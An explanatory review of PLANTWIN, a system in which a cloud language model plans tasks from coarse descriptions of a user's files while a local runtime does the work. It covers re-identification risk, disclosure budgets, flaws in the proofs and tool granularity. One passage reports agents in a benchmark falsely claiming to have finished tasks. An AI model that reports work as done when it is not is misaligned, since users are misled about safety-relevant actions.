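A second claim is easy to misread. Yu and colleagues put the cost of PLANTWIN's privacy-hardening stages at less than 2.2%. This figure comes from an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They ran Kimi on 58 tasks with four versions of the pipeline:

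| Version of the pipeline | Plan quality |
|---|---|
| All four stages | 0.773 |
| Without redaction | 0.790 |
| Without generalisation | 0.775 |
| Without either | 0.788 |

Every version in the experiment gives the planner a description instead of the files. The planner loses very little when that description is also redacted and its values are rounded. The experiment doesn't measure the loss from not seeing the files, which for Kimi was about twice as large.

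Yu and colleagues report the two comparisons separately in the abstract of the journal version. They state that three of the four planners came within about 4% of full-text planning and that the hardening stages add less than 2.2 percentage points of further variation. (The spread in the ablation is 1.7 points, or 2.2% of the lower score.) The abstract gives no figure for the fourth planner, Gemini, which lost 17%.

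The ablation also gives a rough idea of how noisy the score is. With all four stages, Kimi scored 0.773 in the ablation and 0.808 in the main results. The main results include two more tasks, but even if Kimi scored perfectly on both, it averaged at least 0.801 on the other 58. Two runs of what appears to be the same system therefore differ by at least 0.028. That is more than the whole spread among the four versions of the pipeline and not much less than the 0.035 gap between the description and the full text. Kimi's true loss could therefore be close to zero, or twice what Yu and colleagues measured.

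### Compared with redaction and local models

Redacted text produced the best plans in the study, which scored 0.887 with Kimi. Three of the four planners did better with redacted text than with full text, which Yu and colleagues treat as the upper limit on plan quality. The secrets and identifiers may have been a distraction, or the difference may be more noise.

Redaction missed 16.5% of sensitive items on average, but the rate varied widely between types of task. In coding tasks, redaction stopped only 12% of the items, which is close to useless. In document review and API integration, it stopped all of them. Every planner also did better in API integration with redacted text than with a description. A company might reasonably prefer redaction if it only wants to keep recognisable identifiers from the provider and its data holds them in predictable formats.

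The local models did much worse, and even the best of them scored below the keyword rules. When Yu and colleagues repeated these tests while revising the paper, the best local score rose only from 0.567 to 0.578. The higher score came from Gemma-3-1B, which has only a billion parameters. A model nine times its size scored 0.531, and three others managed only a single-operation fallback plan, which scored 0.283.

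### The description has to be right

If the runtime labels a configuration file as a log, the planner will plan as if it were a log. It can't detect the error because it can't open the file.

Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing how the runtime does the extraction. They ran all 60 tasks again with Qwen3.5-2B, a small local model, in place of the fixed rules. The plans got markedly worse for three of the four planners:

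| Planner | Fixed rules | Small local model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.808 | 0.703 |
| GLM 5 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.792 | 0.639 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.689 | 0.703 |

For Kimi, GLM and MiniMax, the loss from poor labels was at least three times the loss from replacing the files with a description. Yu and colleagues found that the small model sometimes gave different objects nearly identical labels. For example, it might call both a configuration file and a log a "structured record" when the file extension was ambiguous. The planners then seemed to request more operations to compensate, which used up disclosure budgets and led to more refusals. Yu and colleagues note that a better prompt or a different small model might have given better results.

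Yu and colleagues recommend the fixed rules wherever file types follow predictable patterns. Their synthetic tasks follow such patterns, which probably makes the rules look more effective than they would be on messier code. A name like `payment_handler.py` makes the file's role clear. In an older codebase, the same logic might be spread over `utils.py` and `core2.py`, and rules based on extensions and text patterns could easily miss it. They didn't test a codebase like that.

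Yu and colleagues' timings raise doubt about this comparison. The main results supposedly come from the fixed rules, which take less than a millisecond. But the timing table for those results includes 13 to 34 seconds of local work per task, which they attribute to the small model. With MiniMax, the run labelled as using fixed rules averaged 53.6 seconds, exactly the sum of 34.3 seconds of local work and 19.3 seconds of waiting for the cloud. Either the timings come from a different run or the small model contributed to the main results.

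The same uncertainty applies to speed. In the tests, planning from a description took longer with every planner. The median time per task rose from 14 to 45 seconds with Gemini, from 17 to 56 with MiniMax, from 28 to 63 with GLM and from 67 to 120 with Kimi. Yu and colleagues say that with fixed rules alone, the total would be roughly the time spent waiting for the cloud. That seems plausible, because nothing else in the pipeline takes noticeable time, but the published timings don't show it.

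### Choosing the steps and doing the work

In an ordinary coding agent, the cloud model decides that the payment module needs an audit, then reads the code and performs the audit itself. With PLANTWIN, the cloud model only makes the decision, and the runtime performs the audit with whatever it has available, perhaps a conventional scanner or a small local model.

The second job is probably more valuable to the developer. A large model reading the payment code might notice that a refund function never checks who is requesting the refund. A scanner that looks for known patterns could miss this. The planner would then receive a result with no findings and compare it accurately with the other module's, and the plan would still score 1.0. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the audits, so we can't tell from their results how often this would happen.

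The comparison with full text doesn't measure this loss either. The score only counts operations from the catalogue, so a planner that read all the code got credit only for choosing the right operations, not for anything it noticed in the code, which removes most of the advantage of reading it. The small gap between the two conditions is therefore decent evidence that a planner can choose among eight analytical operations without seeing the files, but much weaker evidence that a developer would get equally good help.

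Tasks that change something would be harder still. Repairing the refund function requires writing code that fits the existing code, and a planner that knows only that `artifact_17` is a medium-sized payment module can't do that. It could request a repair operation if the catalogue had one, but a local model would have to write the patch.

Yu and colleagues propose an extension in which the cloud side would use the description to build a mock project, with an invented stub for each file, and the planner could run analysis tools there before submitting a plan. They argue that this would reveal nothing more about the real files, provided that the mock project is built only from the description. The argument is sound, but a mock project with no information about the real payment module beyond the description can't contain the module's bug. The planner could use it to check that a plan is consistent,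 which has some value, but not to find out what is wrong with the code. Yu and colleagues haven't tested the idea.

### What perfect non-disclosure means

PLANTWIN's strongest result is that none of the planted secrets reached a planner. Yu and colleagues measure this with *sensitive non-disclosure*, the fraction of a task's sensitive items that do not appear in what the planner receives. PLANTWIN scored 1.0 with all four planners in all ten domains, compared with 0.835 for redaction and 0 for full text.

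The score stayed at 1.0 in the ablation even without the redaction stage. This supports the idea that the fixed form provides the protection, because a form with no room for free text can't contain a password that the search patterns missed. The tests therefore provide very little evidence of how well PLANTWIN's own redaction works, since the form would have stopped the planted items anyway.

The guarantee depends on the local software, because a bug in the projection code or an operation that returns overly specific results could expose a secret. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and did not audit the code. They recommend that anyone who needs stronger assurance add a separate check on every output.

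The score also counts only whether listed items, such as a particular key or email address, appeared, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a reader inferring sensitive information from everything else. Yu and colleagues found that the descriptions alone can often identify the file behind them. In the security review, the provider would receive no source code or keys, but it would still learn that the project has a payment module, that someone changed it recently, that it depends on stored secrets, and, after the audit, that it has a high-severity hard-coded credential.

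## What can a planner piece together from a limited view?

In the security review, the planner never receives the API keys in `.env` and cannot work them out, because a key is a random string and nothing in the description of a payment module depends on it. But a curious provider may want to know other things. *PromptGraph* (2026), a proposal for cleaning prompts before they leave the user's machine, distinguishes recovering a hidden value from inferring a sensitive attribute from the cues that remain. Inference is much harder to prevent. PLANTWIN's perfect non-disclosure score concerns hidden values, and *PAAC* (2026), which describes another system split between a device and the cloud, reports that a passive observer recovered almost no hidden values.

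Yu and colleagues consider three kinds of inference. The provider might work out which real file a description stands for (*re-identification*), recognise the same file in two separate sessions (*linkage*), or deduce the type of project or organisation from the links between objects (*structural inference*).

### How harmless fields form a fingerprint

A planner may be able to identify a specific file by combining descriptions that each fit more than one. "Code file" could describe hundreds of files in a project and "payment module" perhaps three, of which only one may contain both API calls and references to credentials. Personal details combine in the same way. *SurrogateShield* (2026) cites a result by the privacy researcher Sweeney that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population, though each fits a great many people.

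Yu and colleagues tested this with a matching game. The attacker sees one description and has to pick the file behind it from a pool of candidates. The files came from a library of templates for code, configuration, documentation and infrastructure. The main run had 15 candidates and 500 trials, and shorter runs varied the size of the pool:

| What the attacker compares | 5 candidates | 15 candidates | 30 candidates |
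|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 19.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| File type | 63.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| File type and semantic class | 94.1% | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| Full fingerprint | 98.9% | 94.1% | 88.3% |

The full fingerprint added only the content tags and the sensitivity level. It left out the links between objects, so an attacker who also used those links might do even better.

If the attacker guesses at random among equally good matches, its expected accuracy is the number of distinct descriptions in the pool divided by the number of files. With 15 files, 94.1% corresponds to about 14 distinct descriptions, so nearly every file had its own. (File type alone gives 5.9 distinct descriptions in a pool of 30, which fits a system with six types.) The result therefore depends heavily on how varied the templates were. The attacker would do worse against a company with forty near-identical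 payment connectors, because many of its files would have the same description.

The attacker also needs a list of candidate files and has to know how PLANTWIN would describe each one. A provider doesn't normally have such a list for a company's private code. It might have one if the project includes open-source files, or if a colleague has already sent the same files to the model without a filter. In those cases, a match lets the provider look up the file's contents and any publicly known flaws.

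Yu and colleagues suggest three ways to make matching harder, but tested only the first: larger pools of similar files, broader semantic classes, and fewer content tags. PLANTWIN enforces none of them, so whoever deploys it must decide whether to use them. Broader classes could also make the plans worse, as the small local model's near-identical labels seemed to do. Those labels were accidental rather than carefully designed broad classes, but they suggest that planners rely on the same distinctions that identify the files.

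### A budget for each object

PLANTWIN's main defence is the disclosure budget. Each field of a description has a weight, meant to reflect how much it helps an attacker identify the object. The gatekeeper adds up the weights of the fields it has disclosed about an object and releases a new one only if

total so far + weight of the new field ≤ the object's threshold

Sending the same field again costs nothing, since the provider already has it. Yu and colleagues give a requirements document as their sample object, and the default weights price it as follows:

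| Field | Weight | Value in the sample | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type | 0.5 | Document | 0.5 |
| Semantic class | 2.0 | Requirements specification | 2.0 |
| Content tags | 1.0 each | Tables, dates, constraints | 3.0 |
| Usability tags | 0.5 each | Compare, extract constraints | 1.0 |
| Freshness | 0.5 | Recent | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | Restricted | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

Each link to another object adds 3.0, so the document would total 14.0 with two links. The payment module from the security review has one fewer content tag and totals 7.0, or 10.0 with its link to the secret container.

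Two fields in the sample, the size bucket and the confidence score, have no listed weight. Size has only three values, but the confidence score is a number such as 0.86. PLANTWIN groups almost everything else into broad categories, so it is odd that it sends a two-digit number that could help tell similar files apart, and odder that it lists no weight for that number.

The prototype discloses the file type when it registers an object and adds other fields when an operation needs them. This is sensible, but the early fields are the most revealing. File type counts 0.5 toward the disclosure threshold, and file type and semantic class together count 2.5. Those two fields were enough for 78.6% accuracy in the matching game. Any threshold of 2.5 or more can permit that attack, and a lower one would prevent the planner from learning that `artifact_17` is a payment module.

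*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations between agents. In sequences of up to 20 turns, 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. The experiment counted protected values that agents revealed, which is different from narrowing down a description. Still, the result casts doubt on whether slow accumulation is always the main danger, and it suggests that a budget that stops the planner at turn 15 may come too late.

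Yu and colleagues present the matching game as evidence that budgets are necessary. It is decent evidence that some safeguard is necessary, but neither the original experiment nor the later journal version tested the attack with a budget switched on. They argue that a budget leaves more files matching each description, which must be true if it withholds a distinguishing field. How much it lowers the 94.1% is unknown, and readers can't work it out from the weights because they don't state the default thresholds.

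### What the budget costs in plan quality

Yu and colleagues did measure how budgets affect the plans. They multiplied every threshold by the same factor and scored the results:

| Budget relative to the default | Plan quality |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 |
| 0.75 | 0.801 |
| 1.0 | 0.801 |
| 1.5 | 0.783 |

At a quarter of the default budget, the score is 36% lower than at the default, which is a large drop but not the halving the paper describes. Even at half the default budget, the cloud planner did slightly worse than the hand-written keyword rules, which scored 0.653. The small drop at 1.5 times the default is probably noise.

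The planner's use of the budget explains why the score levels off. It used 77.7% of the budget at a factor of 0.75, 62.6% at 1.0 and 46.6% at 1.5. Measured against the default budget, its use rose only from 0.58 to 0.63 to 0.70 as the limit doubled. The default therefore apparently restricts the planner little during a single task. That is good for the plans, but it also means that an attacker watching one task might do nearly as well as one facing no budget.

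The budget has more effect over a long session. In another test, PLANTWIN kept its running totals across 58 tasks. Average plan quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, a small drop that Yu and colleagues emphasise. By the end, however, the planner had used up the budgets in all ten domains, and the gatekeeper had excluded eight objects entirely. Quality fell from 0.753 to 0.520 in coding, about the same as the keyword rules scored there, and from 1.000 to 0.833 in data pipelines. Tasks in both domains return repeatedly to the same objects. Quality rose by 0.133 in document review and 0.185 in security incident response, which kept the average up. Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to context left over from earlier tasks. With so few tasks per domain, chance could explain some of the gains and losses.

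When a developer works on one codebase all week, that work resembles the coding tasks much more than it resembles the average, so the budget would eventually make the planner much less useful to that developer.

The journal version adds a test of the weights themselves. Yu and colleagues predicted in advance that changing them would move plan quality by less than 5 points. They tried three alternatives, adjusting the thresholds each time so that the gatekeeper still admitted about as many requests on a sample of 12 tasks. The prediction failed badly:

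| Weights | Plan quality |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.808 |
| All equal | 0.656 |
| Identifying fields doubled, structural fields halved | 0.673 |
| Structural fields doubled, identifying fields halved | 0.726 |

They conclude that operators should keep the default weights or recalibrate them on their own tasks. They describe the default order as identifiers first, semantic classes second and structural fields last. That doesn't match their own list, which gives links the highest weight, 3.0, because relational structure is "highly identifying".

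More importantly, this test measures only how the weights affect the plans. No planted secret reached the planner under any of the four settings, but the fixed form keeps secrets out whatever the weights are. The weights are meant to limit re-identification, and nobody checked whether one set does that better than another.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alongside the experiments, Yu and colleagues offer three theorems. The first limits how often an attacker can identify the right object:

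chance of a correct match ≤ η / (η + k − 1)

In this formula, k is the minimum number of objects that share everything the planner has seen about the target, and η (eta) is the largest factor by which the attacker's outside knowledge can make one of those objects look more likely than another. The formula describes the worst case, where one object has a weight of η and the other k − 1 objects have a weight of 1 each. The attacker's best chance of identifying the target is the favoured object's share of the total weight.

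With 15 matching objects and no outside knowledge, η is 1 and the limit is 1/15, or 6.7%, the same as guessing. If outside knowledge can favour one object fivefold, the limit rises to 5/19, or 26.3%. At twentyfold, it is 20/34, or about 59%.

The theorem is mathematically sound, but it assumes most of what a user would want to know: that k objects share the disclosed description, that each was equally likely to be the target beforehand, and that η has some reasonable value. In the matching game, nearly every file had a unique description, so k was usually 1, which makes the formula's limit 100%. The theorem is therefore consistent with the 94.1% result, but only because a limit of 100% rules nothing out. The value of η can also be unlimited, for example if the developer's request names the file.

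The third theorem is supposed to fill part of this gap by showing that a budget keeps k from shrinking too far. It states that after disclosures with a total cost of C, the group of matching objects is at least its original size multiplied by e^(−C). For this to hold, each field's weight must be at least the natural logarithm of the number of values the field can take. The logic is that a field with six values could split a group into six parts, so it should cost ln 6, or 1.79. The default weights mostly fail this condition:

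| Field | Values | Weight needed | Default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type | 6 | 1.79 | 0.5 |
| Freshness | 3 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| One usability tag | 2 (present or absent) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| One content tag | 2 (present or absent) | 0.69 | 1.0 |

A weight of 0.5 is too low for any field with two or more possible values. The semantic class's weight of 2.0 is high enough only if the project has seven classes or fewer. PLANTWIN's default settings therefore do not meet the theorem's conditions.

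In the journal version, Yu and colleagues still assume that the condition holds and never compare it with their default settings. They acknowledge among the limitations that the cost model is "a heuristic, not a formal bound", which is correct for the default settings. But they also list the 58-task session as evidence for the theorem. That session shows that the gatekeeper enforces its thresholds, not that the thresholds keep enough files looking alike.

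Higher weights would satisfy the condition without giving much protection. If the sample document's total of 8.0 were accurate, the theorem would guarantee 15 matching objects only if the project started with roughly 45,000, since e^8 is about 2,981. For a project with 500 files, it would guarantee about 0.17 matching files.

The proof also seems to contain an error. It relies on the claim that if a field splits a group into at most b parts, the part containing the target must hold at least 1/b of the group. The largest part must be that big, but the target's part can be smaller. In a project with 14 code files and one secret container, file type has two values, so according to the proof at least 7.5 objects still match after the planner sees the type. If the target is the secret container, only one does. The same problem arises in the security review if `.env` is the project's only store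 of secrets. Yu and colleagues warn elsewhere that a rare semantic class can act as a near-unique signature, but the proof doesn't account for this.

### Recognising the same file later

PLANTWIN gives every object a new random identifier in each session. The payment module might be `artifact_17` on Monday and `artifact_4` on Thursday, so the provider can't link the two by name. But a file's description stays the same unless something about the file changes. If the company has only one high-sensitivity payment module with references to credentials, the provider can likely recognize it from its description despite the new identifier.

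The second theorem concerns linkage. It limits how much more often an attacker can declare a match when the two objects are the same than when they are different. If both sessions reveal only file type and freshness, there are 6 × 3 = 18 possible combinations. When all of them are equally common, an attacker is at most 18 times as likely to declare "same file" for a true match as for a false one. This ratio grows as the sessions reveal more fields in common. The theorem ties its limit to the budget, and a threshold of 8.0 permits a ratio of nearly 3,000, which would be excellent evidence for an attacker. The link to the budget also depends on the weight condition, which the defaults don't meet. Yu and colleagues note that linkage is easier when some combinations are rarer than others, because a rare combination that appears twice is stronger evidence of a match. They didn't run a linkage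 experiment.

The provider also normally knows which account sent a request, so it only has to tell that customer's files apart. The theorem leaves out this advantage.

Linking sessions also undermines the budget. PLANTWIN's published procedure sets every total to zero at the start. If that happens in each new session, Monday's session could reveal the payment module's content tags and Thursday's could reveal its links. A provider that linked the two sessions would have more information than either session's budget allowed. Never resetting the totals would prevent this, but the coding results from the 58-task session show the problem with that. Yu and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover cumulative budgets across sessions.

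### What the links and the whole project reveal

The provider can draw some inferences from how generic labels fit together, without identifying any file. Suppose it sees a payment module, several services that depend on one secret container, and a document whose tags mention regulatory identifiers. It could reasonably guess that the customer is a regulated financial company and that one leaked file would compromise several of its services.

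Yu and colleagues concede that they can't eliminate structural inference. PLANTWIN allows only a few types of link and imposes a heavy penalty for each one, but unusual patterns of dependency remain visible. Removing the links would improve privacy but make it harder for the planner to order its steps. They give no theorem or experiment for structural inference, so how much it reveals is unknown. The operations a customer requests are also informative. For example, a sudden run of security audits probably means that something has gone wrong.

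The budget is poorly suited to this problem because it applies to each object separately. PLANTWIN measures the exposure of the whole system by its most exposed object. If fifty objects each have a total of 7.0, the system's exposure is 7.0, not 350. That makes sense if the concern is that the provider will identify one particular file, but the provider can build a picture of the company from all fifty. In the journal version, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could request harmless-looking operations on many objects and stay within budget on each. They add a limit on requests per turn and call the resulting defence "bounded rather than complete".

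Research on groups of agents has found the same problem. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) uses *composition* for a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses, and rates it as the outcome that step-by-step controls address least. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested scenarios in which no single agent could see the secret but an attacker could derive it by questioning several. The attacker was also given a correct plan for doing so, which makes the test close to a worst case. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formally analyzes agents that pass results along a chain. Even if each agent stays within its own leakage limit, the chain as a whole can leak significantly more. Agents in a chain differ from files in a project, but limiting what each file reveals may likewise fail to limit what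 the files reveal together.

### How hard is the inference in practice?

PLANTWIN's matching game used a simple rule that counted matching fields, but a provider has language models, which can also use vague or noisy clues. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) tested such models on a 2008 case in which two researchers re-identified people in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings. Each attacker received a few of one user's film ratings, with some scores changed by a star and dates shifted by up to three weeks, and had to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the hand-built method from 2008. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, and its results varied a lot between samples. With four or more ratings, both models succeeded more than 90% of the time.

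These percentages don't transfer to PLANTWIN, because two dated film ratings carry much more information than a file type and a freshness bucket, though the attack would still take little effort. The 2008 attack took specialists and a purpose-built algorithm, while the models had general instructions in plain language and a place to run code, so a provider could now try this on every customer.

A planner may even identify someone when nobody intends it to. Ko and colleagues built artificial cases in which an anonymised source and a named source shared a few clues. When asked for an ordinary analysis, with no mention of identities, Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymised source to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An instruction to respect privacy made this less frequent but also made the models worse at the task. A customer also can't rely on such an instruction to stop a provider that wants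 to identify people.

Filtering makes inference harder, but how much harder varies a great deal. Seeam and colleagues attacked the filtered messages themselves, which is the kind of test that PLANTWIN's budget still needs. Across 100 medical-booking tasks, their system cut the attacker's re-identification rate from 64.3% to 23.1% and reduced leakage from the user's stored profile to zero. A filter can therefore remove every listed item and still leave the attacker right almost a quarter of the time.

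The method of filtering matters too. In a test on company transcripts in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.88% of the firms after a conventional tool had masked names and other entities. When a language model did the anonymising, the figure fell to 9.04%. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so a stronger attacker might well recover more. In *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, the tools barely reduced the risk of identification for people whose identifying details were only implied by the text.

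## How coarse should the exposed operations be?

A description determines what the provider sees at the start of a task. After that, the provider receives the result of every operation the planner requests, so disclosure depends on which operations the catalogue offers. The catalogue could offer one operation that does the whole task, a handful that each do a recognisable part of it, or hundreds that each look up one line or field.

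### Three sizes of operation

Yu and colleagues give an example of each size and rate its usefulness and its privacy cost:

| Size | Example | Planning utility | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | `process_project` | Low | Low |
| At the right level | `security_audit(art_1)` | High | Medium |
| Too fine | `read_line(art_1, 42)` | High | High |

With `process_project`, the planner can do little except start the job. The local runtime has to work out the steps itself, so the customer gains almost nothing from a large cloud model. With `read_line`, the planner can work out nearly anything about the code, but reading a 400-line module in full takes 400 requests. Each result also reveals more of the code to the provider. The middle size sits at what Yu and colleagues call the *orchestration boundary*, where the cloud model chooses the steps and their order, and the runtime does any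 work that involves looking at the contents.

They write the designer's problem as an optimisation:

choose the catalogue C with the highest U(C), subject to D(C, T) ≤ ε

Here U(C) is how useful the catalogue is for planning, D(C, T) is the total information disclosed over T turns, and ε is the most disclosure the user will accept. Because ε is a hard limit in this formula, a better plan never justifies exceeding it. The best catalogue also depends on session length, because operations that stay under the limit for 5 turns may exceed it over 50.

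Solving this would require measuring U and D for several catalogues. Yu and colleagues measured only one, with eight roughly medium-sized operations, so the ratings in the table are their judgement. The closest they came to a test was scaling the disclosure budgets up and down, which changed how much of each description the planner saw but not the operations themselves.

### What would one line cost?

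The ratings for `read_line` are odd because PLANTWIN's fixed form has no field that could hold the line. If the planner requested line 42 of the payment module, the runtime could return at most a tag, perhaps one indicating that the line refers to a credential. If the planner already had that tag, the request would reveal nothing new. In PLANTWIN as published, `read_line` would therefore reveal almost nothing and be nearly useless, the opposite of both ratings.

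To give the operation the usefulness and cost listed in the table, Yu and colleagues would have to add a text field to the form, which would remove the property that kept every planted secret from the planners. Their cost model also has no sensible weight for such a field, because its weights reflect how far a field narrows down which file the planner is looking at. Even under the stricter rule in their third theorem, no field needs a weight above the natural logarithm of the number of files, since a field can't split the files into more groups than there are files. For a project with 500 files, this ceiling is 6.2. A line containing a live password would therefore have a lower cost than the sample requirements document, which has a cost of 8.0, and a cost no higher than that of a line containing a closing bracket.

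So a penalty based on the number of schema fields can limit how easily the provider identifies a file, but it can't measure how much the file's contents reveal. To return any free text, a designer would need a second limit, such as a cap on the number of characters, and would still have to recognise any secrets in the text.

### Work and disclosure are separate choices

The table also combines two things that a designer can set separately: how much work an operation does and how much its result reveals. Yu and colleagues formally define the grain of a catalogue as the expected number of weighted fields that one call reveals, which measures only the second. In their three examples, the operations that do more work also disclose less, but this isn't always so:

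| | Result reveals little | Result reveals a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Large unit of work | Audit a whole module and return pass or fail | Print a whole module |
| Small unit of work | Report whether line 42 contains a password | Look up one customer's balance and return the full customer record |

Printing a module is a larger operation than printing a line, and it discloses more.

### The same functions as ten tools, four, two or one

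Yu and colleagues' utility column is easier to test than their privacy column. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how the size of the operations affects an agent's success. The experiment used simulated systems in nine areas, including farming, warehousing, healthcare and home automation, and gave agents four different interfaces to each system's functions and data. Each of nine models small enough to run on local hardware attempted 81 tasks three times through each interface, for a total of 8,748 trials.

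In one task, the agent has to prepare a house for the night. It must put the living room in night mode, lock the doors, start the cameras recording with night vision, check the front-door sensor, review recent events, and add a rule that sounds the alarm if a door opens after 11 p.m. The reference solution differs between interfaces:

| Interface | Tools offered | Calls needed | One of the calls |
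|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 8 | 8 | `read_sensor`, with the sensor's number |
| One tool per type of task | 4 | 3 | `set_room_mode`, with the living room and "night" |
| One tool to read, one to change | 2 | 5 | `smart_home_control`, with the action "set_mode" |
| One tool for everything | 1 | 5 | `smart_home`, with the action "set_mode" |

With eight tools, each call is simple, but the model has to choose among more tools and get eight calls right. With four, three calls are enough, so night mode presumably covers the locks and cameras. With two, the name of the operation moves into an argument and the number of calls rises again. With one, the tool's name doesn't indicate what to do, and the arguments have to specify everything.

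The four-tool interface did best overall:

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Correct tools (F1) | Correct arguments | Trials with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 28.2% |

Task completion was 16.4% higher with four tools than with the finest interface, and 33.6% higher than with a single tool. Eight of the nine models did best with four. With two tools, the models chose the correct one more often, as expected with so few options, but they completed no more tasks than with the finest interface.

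The single tool failed in a more worrying way. In more than a quarter of trials, the model never used it, and instead either claimed to have finished or used tool names learned elsewhere. A homeowner would probably prefer an error message to a false report that a door was locked.

Some of the four-tool advantage may come from shorter tasks rather than clearer tools. The hard tasks needed eight to ten calls with the finest interface, and the agents could take at most ten steps. On average, the models made only 1.0 to 3.7 calls per task, so they often stopped too early. When a model skips a call, all of that call's arguments count as wrong, so an interface that needs three calls instead of eight will score better even if the model understands it no better. Users do benefit from having fewer steps that can go wrong, but this matters less with a planner that can reliably make ten calls in a row.

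Paschalides and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters and the best interface, beat GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion and a poorly matched interface. The interface explains little of the difference between these two models, because Llama 3.2 completed 58% of tasks averaged over all four interfaces, while GPT-OSS completed only 44% with its best. More than half of GPT-OSS's trials ended in errors, mostly because of malformed tool calls.

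The experiment didn't measure disclosure, and the number of tools is a poor guide to it. To check the front door, an agent with the finest interface reads one sensor. With the coarser, four-tool interface, it requests the status of the front door, which presumably covers every device there. The coarser interface needs fewer calls but may reveal more in each, so it could disclose either more or less in total.

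The grouping also affects how easily the runtime can restrict access. With separate tools for reading and changing, the runtime can let the planner query the house but withhold the tool that controls it. If one tool does both, the runtime has to inspect the action argument in every call to tell a query from a command. The four-tool interface, which suited these models best, separates checking status from taking action, so it is also reasonably convenient for access control.

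### What would a perfect planner gain from coarseness?

A perfect planner would show almost none of these differences. The single tool performs the same operations as the eight to ten fine ones, so it would just fill in the right arguments. Given enough steps, it could also combine finer tools to do anything the four-tool interface does. Extra options wouldn't hurt its performance because it could ignore them.

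In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a corresponding result about observations. Suppose one observation is a blurred version of another, meaning that someone could produce it from the sharper one, perhaps by adding random noise, without looking at the world again. Then a perfect decision-maker never does better on average with the blurred version, whatever the decision and payoffs, because anyone with the sharper observation can blur it themselves and act on the result. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one observation is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a blurred version of the first.

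For example, suppose a file handles payments, logins or log messages, each with equal probability, and each kind calls for a different operation. The planner scores 1 for choosing the correct operation and 0 otherwise. With a precise label, it always scores 1. If the runtime labels both payment and login files "sensitive", the planner is still right about log files but has to guess between the other two, so its expected score is

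1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

A description can safely merge two cases when they call for the same plan. If payment and login files both call for a security audit, for example, one label for both works as well as two separate ones. But the designer has to know in advance which cases can be merged, for tasks that users haven't yet requested.

In document review, all four planners tested did better with PLANTWIN's description than with the files themselves. The runtime computes the description from the files, so it can omit information but not add any. By Blackwell's theorem, a perfect planner would therefore never gain from receiving the description instead. But the theorem assumes a decision-maker that processes information without effort or distraction. A language model has to find the relevant details in a long prompt and can miss them, so a shorter description may help by doing some of that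 selection in advance. Some of the gain may also come from the special prompt that accompanied the descriptions, which the theorem doesn't cover because the prompt can't be computed from the files.

If coarse operations help mainly because models are imperfect, better models should gain less from them. Results from Paschalides and colleagues give this some support. With the four-tool interface, their three most successful models completed only about 3 to 4 percentage points more of the tasks than their average with the other three interfaces. The next five models gained 7 to 17 points. The weakest model also gained little, but it failed most tasks with every interface. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, though Paschalides and colleagues also suggest that interface design may matter less for cloud models, which they didn't test.

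A frontier planner might therefore do as well with ten tools as with four, or better. A designer would give such a planner coarse operations for privacy and control, and shouldn't count on better plans.

### The best size changes during a task

Designers who offer a fixed catalogue of operations of one size also assume that this size suits every step. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CIPO*, studied agents that could use both single tools and *skills*, sequences of tools that the agent calls as one operation. They built the skills from sequences that often recurred in successful runs, such as listing a directory and then reading a file. A skill worked better in 37% of the states they examined, a single tool worked better in 21%, and the two did about equally well in the remaining 42%.

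One of their skills inspects a PDF and then reads a given range of pages. When the needed pages are already known, the skill saves the planner a decision. Otherwise, the planner may do better by inspecting the document first and then choosing the pages. The skill hides the inspection result that would have improved this choice, so a real model does worse with the coarser view, much as Blackwell's perfect decision-maker would. Finer control can also disclose less, since a planner given the document's structure might request three pages instead of thirty.

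Giving an agent both sizes helps only modestly unless it can choose well between them. Li and colleagues trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to make this choice. The training method takes a run, goes back to the first point where the model could have used the other size, makes that choice instead, and lets the model finish the task. It then adjusts the rewards to favour whichever version did better. On one benchmark, they checked whether the environment ended up in the required state:

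| What the models had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Single tools only | 14.8% |
| Single tools and skills | 17.7% |
| Single tools and skills, with training on the choice | 25.2% |

A company that rents a cloud planner usually can't train it this way, so it would have to rely on the planner's existing judgement. The company should also keep the catalogue fairly small. Li and colleagues built their skills by repeatedly merging common sequences, and success improved as the limit on merging rounds rose to 50 but fell at 100 and 200. They attribute the decline to redundant skills, which make it harder to choose the right one.

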